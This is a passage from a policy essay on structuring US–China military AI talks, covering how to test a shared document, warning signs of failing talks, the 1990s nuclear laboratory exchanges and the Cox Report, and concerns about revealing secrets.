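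The people who wrote the document should not be the players, because after months together they will predict each other well whatever it contains. Duty officers and junior staff would make a fairer test. Half of them could read the document beforehand and half could play without it. If the readers score no better than the others, the document has failed.

Each delegation could also summarise the other's position and ask the other whether the summary is accurate. If Chinese delegates reject three American attempts to explain why Golden Dome worries Beijing, the Americans have not yet understood the objection and may be responding to a concern China did not raise. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion column, sets a similar standard for the official talks, which is that each side should see enough of the other's fears, and of its efforts to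 manage them, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

A government that can predict exactly what its rival will tolerate can also use that knowledge to go right up to the limit. Some of the scenarios should therefore have one side deliberately probe the other's limits, so that the delegates can see whether the document makes probing easier.

### Signs of failure

The first sign of trouble would probably be delays in the talks. According to Xiao's September article, Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin government talks on AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported Bessent's estimate that these could start within four to eight weeks. By September the target for an exchange had moved to November, and that date may have been missed too. Delays of this length are normal in diplomacy, but AI systems change considerably in six months.

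Another sign of failure is an agenda that drifts, as when a session on early warning turns into one on chip exports. Bishop's proposed agenda already runs from nuclear command to financial stability and job losses, so the easier subjects could crowd out the nuclear ones. The absence of soldiers is easier to observe. If two or three meetings pass without an officer who has worked in a command post, the talks are no longer about military AI.

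Suspended channels are the clearest sign, and there have been several. Besides the maritime meetings, China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024, eight months after the first round, over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing treats such talks as a favour that it can withdraw, while Washington thinks both sides need them most when relations are bad. The delegates could agree in advance which parts of the procedure would continue during a suspension. The monthly list of incidents might continue, because officials could exchange it by email without meeting.

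### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

The two countries once cooperated technically on a far more secret subject than AI. From the mid-1990s, scientists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with colleagues from the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to guard and account for nuclear material and how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

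The exchanges ended the following year. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report that accused China of stealing design information on seven American thermonuclear warheads. The Cox Report listed contacts with laboratory scientists among the ways China had gathered information. China denied the charge, and scholars at Stanford University later disputed much of the committee's evidence. The exchanges may also have ended because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade earlier in May, apparently by mistake. China had suspended arms control talks in response.

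The scientists had chosen a subject on which each country benefited from the other's competence, since neither wants the other to lose plutonium. This shared interest did not protect them once anyone who had met a Chinese weapons scientist looked suspect. A scandal about stolen AI models could bring similar suspicion on a military AI dialogue, even if no delegate had seen the models.

To prepare for this, the organisers could have counterintelligence officers approve each paper before a meeting and record what the delegates handed over. Leaders in Congress could see that record every year instead of having to demand it after a scandal. These steps would not have stopped the Cox committee, but they would have let the laboratories answer it sooner.

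### Secrets and time

The same fear lies behind the main objection to the procedure, which is that talks reveal secrets or give a rival time to catch up. The concern about secrets deserves the more careful answer. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* shows how hard it can be to verify a treaty without exposing secrets. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Each inspection would have provided both reassurance and a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks. The article argues that AI makes the problem worse, because better analysis lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data.

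A shared account of effects avoids most of this, because there is no limit to verify. The difficulty returns only when an owner has to support a correction, and the owner can then leave the point in dispute. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends similar restraint for talks on commercial AI safety. It says neither side should share specialised knowledge that could increase biological risks or explain how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data. It wants AI developers to help the government decide what is safe to say, while officials keep the companies' own interests in mind. But during the Cold War, American scientists told Soviet counterparts about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer.

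If the governments ever want to verify each other's claims, they will need a way to do so without exposing their systems, and they won't be able to develop one during a summit. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to argue that the technical work should start now, even if a political opening looks unlikely. He also proposes an exchange between verification experts.

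The worry about time is weaker, because a rival gains time only if the other side slows down, and the procedure does not require either side to delay a programme. The critics would be right if the Pentagon postponed a tracking system to keep the talks pleasant. China has its own version of the objection. The Korea Times cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. Both governments could answer their critics by stating in the document's first paragraph that it does not limit either side's forces or research.

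A delegation can't avoid revealing some of what it doesn't know, because an experienced listener will learn from the questions it asks. American officers who keep asking how China would disperse its launchers, for example, have probably not worked it out. If a government thinks a question would reveal too much, it can leave that question to its Track 2 experts, whose ignorance gives away much less.
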